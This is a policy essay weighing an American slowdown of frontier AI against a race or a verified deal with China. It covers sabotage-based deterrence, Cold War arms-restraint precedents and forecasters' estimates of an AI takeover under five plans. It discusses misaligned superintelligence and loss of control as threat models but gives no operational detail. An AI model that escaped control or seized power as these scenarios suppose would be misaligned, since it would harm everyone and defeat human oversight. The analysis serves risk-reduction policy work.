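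Several measures that make a slowdown work better would also make it look more threatening to China. Shielded sites and unreleased models protect the lead from theft, but they also hide what the labs are doing. Chip controls help most if America tightens them well before it slows down, but that order would also look most like preparation for dominance. The Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese rentals of American chips three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open after that meeting.

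America could reduce the suspicion by slowing down in ways that outsiders can see. A cap on research compute would leave some evidence, because compute that serves customers brings in revenue, and investors demand accounts of that revenue. Keeping several commercial labs would also look less alarming than merging them at a secret site. Washington could announce in advance what would end the slowdown and publish its safety findings. None of these steps would rule out a hidden project. Only inspections could come close to doing so, but they would expose some of the secrets that the slowdown depends on.

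### What Chinese officials and experts say

After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, Chinese state media treated the idea as a way to contain China. Qi noted that Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and described the essay as an effort to protect the American lead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protected investors' interests. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they themselves would do to others.

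Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific. He said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and he neither offered to match a slowdown nor ruled it out. His reply is better evidence of Beijing's position than the experts' comments are, because editors at a state newspaper choose which experts to quote.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the writer mentioned how long the two Cold War superpowers had taken to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The Chinese participant replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets.

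These critics could cite Amodei's essay, which did ask for measures that would hold China back. To convince Beijing of its motives, an American government would have to explain why it was slowing its own labs while also restricting China's. The honest explanation is that a slower China gives America more time, but Beijing objects to that aim.

### China's own rules

The Chinese government regulates AI products more strictly than the US government does. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

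These rules would do little to slow an intelligence explosion. The 2023 measures exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a lab could train a powerful model and use it to build the next one without the assessment the measures otherwise require. American bills that focus on releasing models have the same gap.

Chinese leaders talk about the larger dangers of AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks, and the government's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a risk. The framework is guidance and sets no limit on training. Beijing could still use its power over companies to impose one quickly if it decided the danger was real.

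### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on principles and channels for talking, but not on any limits to AI development. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts. Official talks on AI safety then lapsed until 2026.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails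 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent still expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military action. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

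Xi's statements carry little risk for him while Trump is the one refusing, so they do not show that China would accept a limit on its own labs. The incident channel could still help with a slowdown, because Washington could use it to tell Beijing about a halt before announcing it, explain what incident or test result caused it, and say what would allow work to restart. Beijing might not believe the message, but it would have less reason to assume the worst.

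Other American policies have the opposite effect. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that America had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed groups, according to the business news outlet Yicai. China would probably object in the same way to a coalition of democracies that hosted American data centres.

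### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a theory of the fourth response. It argues that no great power will let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should deter any state from seeking a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

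Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep such a standoff stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. Letting rivals see inside would also help a slowdown. A government that hid its work to protect its lead would remove the reassurance that keeps a rival from acting.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Beijing would have to judge from outside how close an American lab was to superintelligence, when even evaluators with access to the labs disagree about how fast research is going. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that misjudged a rival's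 progress could act too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

Sabotage also might not work, and a state might not dare to try it. An attack on one site might only delay a country that had copies of its models and spare chips elsewhere. An open attack on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that America seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This suggests that leaders may fear a rival's weapon and still decide that stopping it is too dangerous.

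A visible slowdown would probably make Chinese sabotage less likely while it lasted, because China would already be catching up and an attack might persuade America to return to full speed. China would be most tempted to attack just before American labs restarted, particularly if they had spent the pause preparing for a final sprint. A plan to hold American labs to China's pace would not create this added temptation, because it involves no restart.

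### Why the case for racing may favour a deal

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might start a war. Developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of their AI. Even a successful project would put so much power in a few hands that it could undermine democracy at home.

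Some researchers conclude that China and the leading country face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does.

Some invented numbers show what separates the two. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to China, losing control of AI is worth −10, and mutual restraint is worth 6. If q is the chance that a country racing alone loses control, racing alone is worth

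10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q.

If q is above 20 percent, racing alone is worth less to China than the 6 it gets from keeping a deal. At 30 percent, racing alone is worth 4, so China would rather keep the deal. At 10 percent, it is worth 8, and China would be tempted to cheat. In either case, if China expected America to race in secret, it might race too, because losing to America could be worse than sharing the danger.

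The argument therefore depends more on what leaders believe about the risk than on the true figure. American officials who think the risk is low are easy to find, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what Xi thinks. A frightening incident or good evidence from safety research could raise both governments' estimates of the risk above the threshold, so America has a reason to share alarming research results with Beijing even when it keeps its methods secret.

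### Threatening to throttle trade

Pressure from outside AI, such as trade restrictions, could also reduce the incentive to cheat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It calls for America to seek a mutual deal and to be ready to restrict trade with China to get one. In the example above, with a 10 percent risk, China gains 2 by racing while America holds back. A trade penalty that reduced China's payoff by more than 2 would remove that gain.

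A government can preserve its lead most safely by holding its labs to China's pace, but this would keep China behind for as long as the policy lasted, so Beijing would have no reason to agree to it. A mutual deal would have to offer China something better, such as equal limits on research or a way to catch up.

A threat to cut trade has one advantage over a threat to resume racing. A president who has publicly warned that a race could end in catastrophe cannot convincingly threaten to start one. Cutting trade would be costly, but it would not make AI more dangerous.

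Beijing might doubt the trade threat too. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China retaliated and restricted rare earths, and within about five weeks both countries had cut their tariffs. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi extended the truce by only two months at their September 2026 summit.

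The threat of lost trade may also be too small to sway China. Americans bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods in 2024, a little over 2 percent of China's GDP. Halving those purchases would cost China at most about 1 percent of GDP, and less if its exporters found other buyers. A government that thought superintelligence would decide the balance of world power might accept that loss. The threat would be much stronger if the European Union joined, since it buys a comparable amount, but Washington would have to ask allies that already resent its demands on chip tools.

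Thorbecke takes the opposite view on tactics and wants AI safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, writing that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." That probably works better for modest cooperation, such as reporting incidents, because both sides benefit and neither needs to be pressured. Limits on training are different, since China would be giving up a chance to win. Washington could keep the incident channel out of any trade dispute and save the threat for a deal on training.

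### Bargaining while the lead shrinks

A slowdown weakens America's bargaining position if it comes before a deal. Suppose America has a six-month lead and stops completely while China keeps moving at full American speed. After three months of talks, half the lead is gone and China has conceded nothing in return, so it has a reason to prolong the talks. If American labs had slowed to half speed instead, four and a half months of the lead would remain, and if they had matched China's pace, all six would.

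If America halted with a six-month lead, China would draw level in about 11 months, even if it slowed to 53 percent of America's speed before the halt. Arms control talks can easily take longer than that. America and the Soviet Union needed 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, to negotiate their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences.

American public opinion could also encourage Beijing to wait. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. If Chinese leaders expect American voters to force a slowdown anyway, they have less reason to make concessions to get one.

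Compute would give America some bargaining power even after its research lead had gone. America could offer to relax chip controls if China accepted limits America could verify, or warn that American labs could pull ahead again. The offer is more believable than the threat, and America could withdraw access more easily if it rented out compute instead of selling chips.

The best approach for America is probably to start by slowing to China's pace, which would preserve the American lead, and offer to slow further only as China slows too. Most of the negotiating would have to happen before AI research was close to full automation. Once it was close, China would have the most reason to make a deal, but also the most reason to consider sabotage.

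## Have leading states held back their own technology before?

American presidents have held back weapons several times since 1945, but these were mostly weapons they thought they didn't need. When a weapon looked decisive, they built it, or paused only while the Soviet Union paused too. The table compares six cases.

| Case | America's lead | What America gave up | What its rivals did | How long America held back |
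|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Four years | Nothing, though it offered to disarm under a treaty | The Soviet Union rejected the treaty and built a bomb | Not at all |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Four years in atomic bombs | Nothing | The Soviet Union had one by 1955 | Not at all |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Ahead, by its own estimate | Test explosions | The Soviet Union stopped, then resumed | About 34 months |
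| Biological weapons, 1969 | Unknown | All of them | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded | 57 years so far |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | None in numbers | Several thousand warheads | Moscow announced similar cuts | 35 years so far, for the most part |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | None | Tests it had no known plan to run | Russia and China refused to join | Over four years so far |

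### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

America tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. American officials had expected to keep their monopoly longer. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have owned every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to enrichment plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and inspections later. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December,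 and its Security Council veto kept the plan from going further. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though some of that support may be shallow or cynical.

America offered a deal in the Baruch Plan but did not slow down while it waited for an answer. Its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949. It did hold back in one way, by never using its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force. Because America kept building bombs, we can learn little from the case about what happens when a leader slows its own work. It does give an idea of how long talks can take, since the first round lasted six and a half months, about as long as America's whole lead in AI today.

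The Soviet test led Washington to consider a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to start an all-out effort to build one. All eight members at the meeting, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it. They thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that the weapon's only use would be to kill civilians on a vast scale.

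The members disagreed about whether restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six wanted America to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought America could probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

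The commissioners were also divided and told President Truman they could not agree, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman asked his closest advisers whether the Soviets could build the bomb. They said yes, and on January 31, 1950, he ordered the work to continue. America tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb powered partly by fusion in August 1953. It tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, six years after the committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade.

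Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, still judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He argued that America had enough atomic bombs to stay safe even if it started late on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. They could both be right, since America might have been safe without a hydrogen bomb even if the Soviets had built one.

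York's argument applies to AI only if America's nuclear weapons would still deter a China that had superintelligence. In that case, America could accept China developing it first. The argument does not apply if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as some advocates of racing believe.

### Three years without nuclear tests

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest precedent for a slowdown. It lasted almost as long as the longest slowdowns now under discussion. It stopped test explosions, an essential step in building better weapons, while laboratory work continued, much as a limit on large training runs would leave AI labs free to do other research.

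The Soviet Union was the first to halt nuclear testing, announcing a unilateral stop at the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, explain that this put Washington under great political pressure because people around the world feared radioactive fallout. President Eisenhower first agreed to a conference of scientists on detecting tests. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets did too.

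All three nuclear powers hurried to test more weapons before the halt began on October 31. The year passed without a treaty. In his December 1959 *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower said that America was free to test again but would give notice first, and that weapon research and laboratory experiments would continue. America then did not test for another 20 months, despite having made no formal commitment and although the Pentagon kept pressing to resume.

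The treaty talks stalled over inspections. American negotiators first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered eight to ten enough, but the Soviets would accept only two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. A country that is behind can therefore have a reason to refuse inspections even if it is not cheating.

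The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It conducted 31 tests in three months, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. America resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. The delay was partly deliberate, because President Kennedy tried diplomacy first. But the Soviets had evidently prepared for their tests while the moratorium was still in force.

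In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium" on nuclear tests, according to the State Department's *October 1961* list of documents. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but they continued testing underground.

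The moratorium did not obviously leave America worse off in the long run, and it spared the world almost three years of fallout. The way it ended shows the danger for an AI slowdown, because a rival that secretly prepared to restart could gain months on a government that had dismantled its own capacity. American AI labs would be better placed than Kennedy was, because their chips would still be serving customers and the labs could quickly return them to research.

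### Weapons America could do without

On November 25, 1969, after a review by the National Security Council, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon extended the decision to toxins three months later, and America had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

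Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. Defence planners may have feared that poorer hostile countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". America therefore had a selfish reason to discourage a cheap weapon that would help its enemies more than itself.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their weapons programme, hiding much of it in a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989,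 and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed America also had a secret biological weapons programme until he visited American sites in 1991. If his colleagues believed this too, America's restraint had failed to reassure them even though it was real. America kept its promise after learning of the Soviet programme, and could do so because its security did not depend on these weapons.

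The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went better. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, the American government worried that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that America would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Yeltsin added more in January 1992. By comparison, negotiators had needed almost five years to reach the partial test ban of 1963.

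The cuts were quick, but neither side could inspect the other's. Moscow withdrew and dismantled many warheads, but outsiders still do not know how many it kept. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an American admiral who put the present number at up to 2,000, and an independent estimate of 1,477. Even so, these informal promises have outlasted two treaties, one on medium-range missiles that ended in 2019 and another on long-range weapons that expired in 2026. They may not last much longer. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role.

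America gave up even less in April 2022, when it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Russia had blown up one of its own satellites five months earlier, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because debris threatens everyone's satellites, including those of the country running the test. The pledge does not forbid developing anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that America had not announced any plan to field such a missile since the Cold War and could still test missiles against simulated targets.

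By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise. Russia and China had not, and in December 2022 both voted against a UN resolution supporting it. They want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would restrict American plans for missile defence. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values.

America has kept the pledge, but the secretary of the Air Force has confirmed that the country has put other weapons into orbit. O'Meara (2026) writes in *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* that this has raised fears of an arms race. Limits on AI could shift competition in the same way. If a government restricted only large training runs, for example, labs could instead work on getting more from existing models.

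### When rivals followed

America's four acts of restraint suggest that rivals follow when they share the leader's fear. In 1991, Washington and Moscow both worried about losing control of Soviet warheads. In 1958, both faced public anger over fallout. Russia and China had less reason to join the 2022 pledge. It restricted a kind of test they had both run, but left America free to pursue the weapons that worried them.

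This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger China as well as America. But Beijing would have to believe in the danger, and its current signals are mixed. If Beijing were convinced, the events of 1991 suggest that America could announce a slowdown and invite China to match it without waiting for a treaty. But that approach worked when Moscow badly wanted better relations with Washington and could hardly afford its arsenal, and neither is true of Beijing now.

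A government could also make its restraint conditional by law. In 1985 Congress barred anti-satellite tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not conduct them either. A similar law could limit American AI labs until Chinese labs crossed a stated threshold, which would reassure voters that America would not keep holding back while China overtook it. But in 1986 President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the test ban, so such a law could be short-lived.

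### What each side could see

Restraint held up best where cheating was visible or mattered little. Monitoring stations could detect atmospheric nuclear tests, so the Soviets had little hope of resuming them secretly and announced that they would resume. A destroyed satellite leaves debris that many countries can track, so the State Department described the anti-satellite pledge as "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade because its laboratories looked much like civilian ones.

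AI research is more like the biological programme than nuclear testing because it is hard to monitor from abroad. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. The General Advisory Committee noted that nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, but an AI lab can test a new model indoors without any foreign government noticing.

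How easily an activity can be detected also affects whether governments agree to limit it. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty allowed underground tests largely because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. A similar limit on AI might cover new data centres and public releases but miss what labs do in private, as current American bills and Chinese rules do.

### Private labs, sales and copying

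In all six cases the government owned the weapons and paid for the work. Truman, Nixon and Bush could change course with an order. A president who wants to slow AI has to restrain private companies that can sue, lobby and appeal to their investors. Eisenhower and Kennedy struggled to resist pressure from state-funded weapons laboratories, and private companies have more money and more freedom to campaign than those laboratories had.

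Commercial nuclear fuel is a better comparison for AI than the hydrogen bomb, because AI labs earn tens of billions of dollars a year and giving up the bomb would have cost nobody any sales. In 1976 and 1977 Presidents Ford and Carter held back the reprocessing of spent fuel from American power plants, because it separates plutonium that could be used in bombs. A private reprocessing plant in South Carolina was nearly ready to open. The government hoped other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan carried on. Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, yet no company opened a commercial plant in the decades that followed, mainly because fresh uranium was cheaper. America was therefore able to restrain a private industry, but that industry had little profit to lose. AI labs would lose less revenue if a slowdown let them keep selling their existing models, but they would still lose some.

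Copying is also much faster in AI. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb closely copied it. They still needed four years, because they had to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium. Stolen model weights require no such work, so a leader in AI cannot count on a similar delay.

A misaligned model would endanger its own builder, which is a stronger reason for restraint than existed for most of these weapons. America would gain something by not building such a model even if China built one, much as it protects its own satellites by not creating debris. None of the six cases involved both this kind of danger and a weapon that leaders thought could decide a war.

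### How the choice of cases changes the answer

An advocate of a slowdown could cite only 1991 and the anti-satellite pledge, and an opponent could cite only the moratorium and the Soviet biological programme. Moscow at least initially matched two of the four acts of restraint. Even if those four were a random sample, the true rate of matching could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They are not a random sample, and they are not independent, because American officials judged later proposals partly by how the moratorium had ended.

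The list is also skewed towards documented disputes, because historians rarely write about a weapon that a government quietly decided not to develop. All six cases involve America after 1945, mostly in competition with one rival.

An older case is more hopeful. In 1858 Britain had the largest navy, and the official in charge of its ship design advised against introducing costly new types of warship until a rival forced Britain to. Britain already led in the existing types and could only lose by making them obsolete. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859. Britain had the industry to catch up quickly and launched a larger one, *Warrior*, about a year later. America's advantage in chips might let it wait in the same way, but only until AI systems do most of the research.

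## Is it better than a deal with China or an open race?

The writers who have compared these plans in the most detail rank a government-led slowdown above an open race and well below a verified deal with China. A deal would allow several years for safety work instead of several months, but they think one is unlikely.

### Odds for five plans

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, Lifland compared the plans. Hamamoto reproduces the estimates, which assume that America starts each plan in early 2029. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that a deal is substantially better than the four plans below it in the table. The last column gives the range of guesses from five of the scenario's writers.

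| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified deal | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage plan | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Government-led slowdown | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Company-led slowdown | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Open race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

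By these estimates, a government-led slowdown lowers the risk of a takeover by 20 percentage points and a deal lowers it by 47. Even with the slowdown, a takeover is more likely than not.

Extra time cannot explain all of the improvement. A company-led slowdown lasts only about five weeks longer than an open race, yet Lifland estimates its risk as 15 points lower. Most of that difference probably comes from having a leading lab that takes the danger seriously. A government that delayed its labs without making them use the time well might reduce the risk by much less than 20 points.

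Marsh, who ranks the plans in much the same order, writes that an AI or human takeover is "at least half as likely" under a deal as under a government that builds a lead and uses it to slow down. His argument makes sense only if he means that a deal would cut the risk by half or more, although the phrase literally means a cut of half at most. Lifland's estimates, 28 percent for a deal and 50 percent for the sabotage plan, come close to that, but they leave out takeovers by people.

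AI Futures Project gives a more hopeful example of what America could do alone. Outside assessors would estimate each lab's risk, and the government would limit it. In the example, this cuts the chance of a takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while America stays ahead of China. Three labs each running a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months. The project chose these numbers for illustration and calls the limit "enormously high" compared with those in aviation.

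### How hard is alignment?

*AI 2040* gives widely differing estimates of the risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a takeover in an open race at 90 percent, and Greenblatt puts it at 45. If a leading lab uses up some of its lead, Kokotajlo and Larsen put the chance at about 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20. The table, however, lists Lifland's estimate for that plan as 60 percent, so differences of ten points mean little.

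Other writers often repeat two older estimates from Greenblatt, about 45 percent with minimal effort and about 7 percent with a strong international deal. These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about how much a deal would help. The *AI 2040* writers' individual estimates for a deal now range from 19 to 30 percent.

If these figures are comparable, Greenblatt thinks a careful leading lab could achieve nearly as much as a deal. Kokotajlo thinks such a lab would remove less than a quarter of the risk. He told 80,000 Hours that a deal would leave roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, far below his 70 percent for a company-led slowdown. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy therefore have less reason to hold out for a deal.

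People who expect making advanced AI safe to be very hard often want a halt. In 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared four scenarios: an international halt, an American national project, lightly regulated competition between companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They favoured the halt because they thought the other three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

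Nate Soares, of the same institute, doubts that even a deal allowing slow progress would work. In comments quoted by thezvi, Soares expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and continue. A slow, careful effort might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The objection is more serious for a plan that uses a short lead to slow down, because researchers would rely on AI under time pressure and could not stop for long if the results looked bad.

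*AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a halt and grants that its simplicity would make it harder for regulators to botch. But it predicts that a halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, and that less safety research would get done in the meantime because researchers would have only weaker models to study.

### Could a deal be verified, and would it last?

In *AI 2040*, America and China declare their large chip purchases, inspect each other's data centres and install devices that detect training. *AI 2040* estimates that each side could become confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1 percent of its compute, and that turning the hidden chips into a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. Kokotajlo says the equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

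Chip smuggling could spoil a deal with China even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo points out that China may not know where its smuggled chips are, and so could not prove that it had no secret project. A deal could also break down for political reasons. Alexander considers such a breakdown the biggest danger of going too slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

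By Lifland's numbers, the case for seeking a deal depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. Suppose America must choose between a government-led slowdown, with a 55 percent risk, and seeking a deal, with a 28 percent risk if talks succeed and a 75 percent risk if they fail and an open race follows. Seeking a deal would be safer only if the talks had more than a 43 percent chance of success. The writers put the chance of a deal at 3 to 15 percent, or 5 to 20 percent in Kokotajlo's interview. A serious American effort would raise the chance, but perhaps not above 43 percent.

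Alexander uses similar reasoning against campaigners who want safety-minded labs to stop immediately, whatever their competitors do. He fears the campaigners would give up a workable fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause. A government can avoid most of this trade-off by slowing its labs while it negotiates, as Lifland and Kokotajlo now recommend.

### Is the lead long enough without a treaty?

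Parrack thinks America's advantage in compute lets it pace its labs without a treaty. But Parrack assumes that pacing makes AI safer, and asks only what it would do to national security. Lifland could agree with Parrack about national security and still think a slowdown by one country leaves far too much risk.

Lifland disagrees more sharply with Amodei. Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and says little about international coordination, so Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work. If Lifland is right, no lead America has or could plausibly build would give them enough time.

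Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to using a lead to slow down for a different reason. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that the plan is functionally the same as racing, because labs must first accelerate to gain as much of a lead as possible, and each can tell itself that it is one of the good ones. Buterin was writing about companies, but his objection applies fully to a government that races until 2028 to build a lead of one or two years. It applies less to a government that starts slowing its labs now.

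### The American politicians who reject a slowdown

President Trump rejects the premise of these comparisons. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes his September reply to calls for a slowdown: "Whoever wins AI, wins." Trump called the warnings a hoax, said robots would not take over the world, and said the only safeguard America needed was a strong and intelligent president. For someone who thinks a takeover is impossible, slowing down has drawbacks and hardly any benefit.

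Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting to limit their legal liability for a damaging cyberattack. But a lab that slows alone mostly helps its competitors, which is why the labs want a common rule. Sacks also expects regulation to protect the leading companies from newer rivals, whereas Trump asked why industry leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them.

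In September, congressional leaders said that something should be done but had no firm plans. Much therefore depends on Trump, whose position could still change. Kokotajlo notes that the administration went from condemning Biden's licensing ideas to shutting down Anthropic's best models over a security flaw. The shutdown order shows the White House will act quickly against a danger it believes in. So far it has believed in the danger of hacking, which officials could see demonstrated, but not in that of an AI takeover.

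### What happens when the lead is gone

If America holds its labs to China's pace, the slowdown has no built-in end. If it slows them further and uses up its lead, Chinese labs eventually catch up, and the government has to resume development, hand control to AI, coerce China or negotiate. It needs to choose well before then, because coercion is possible only while some of the lead remains.

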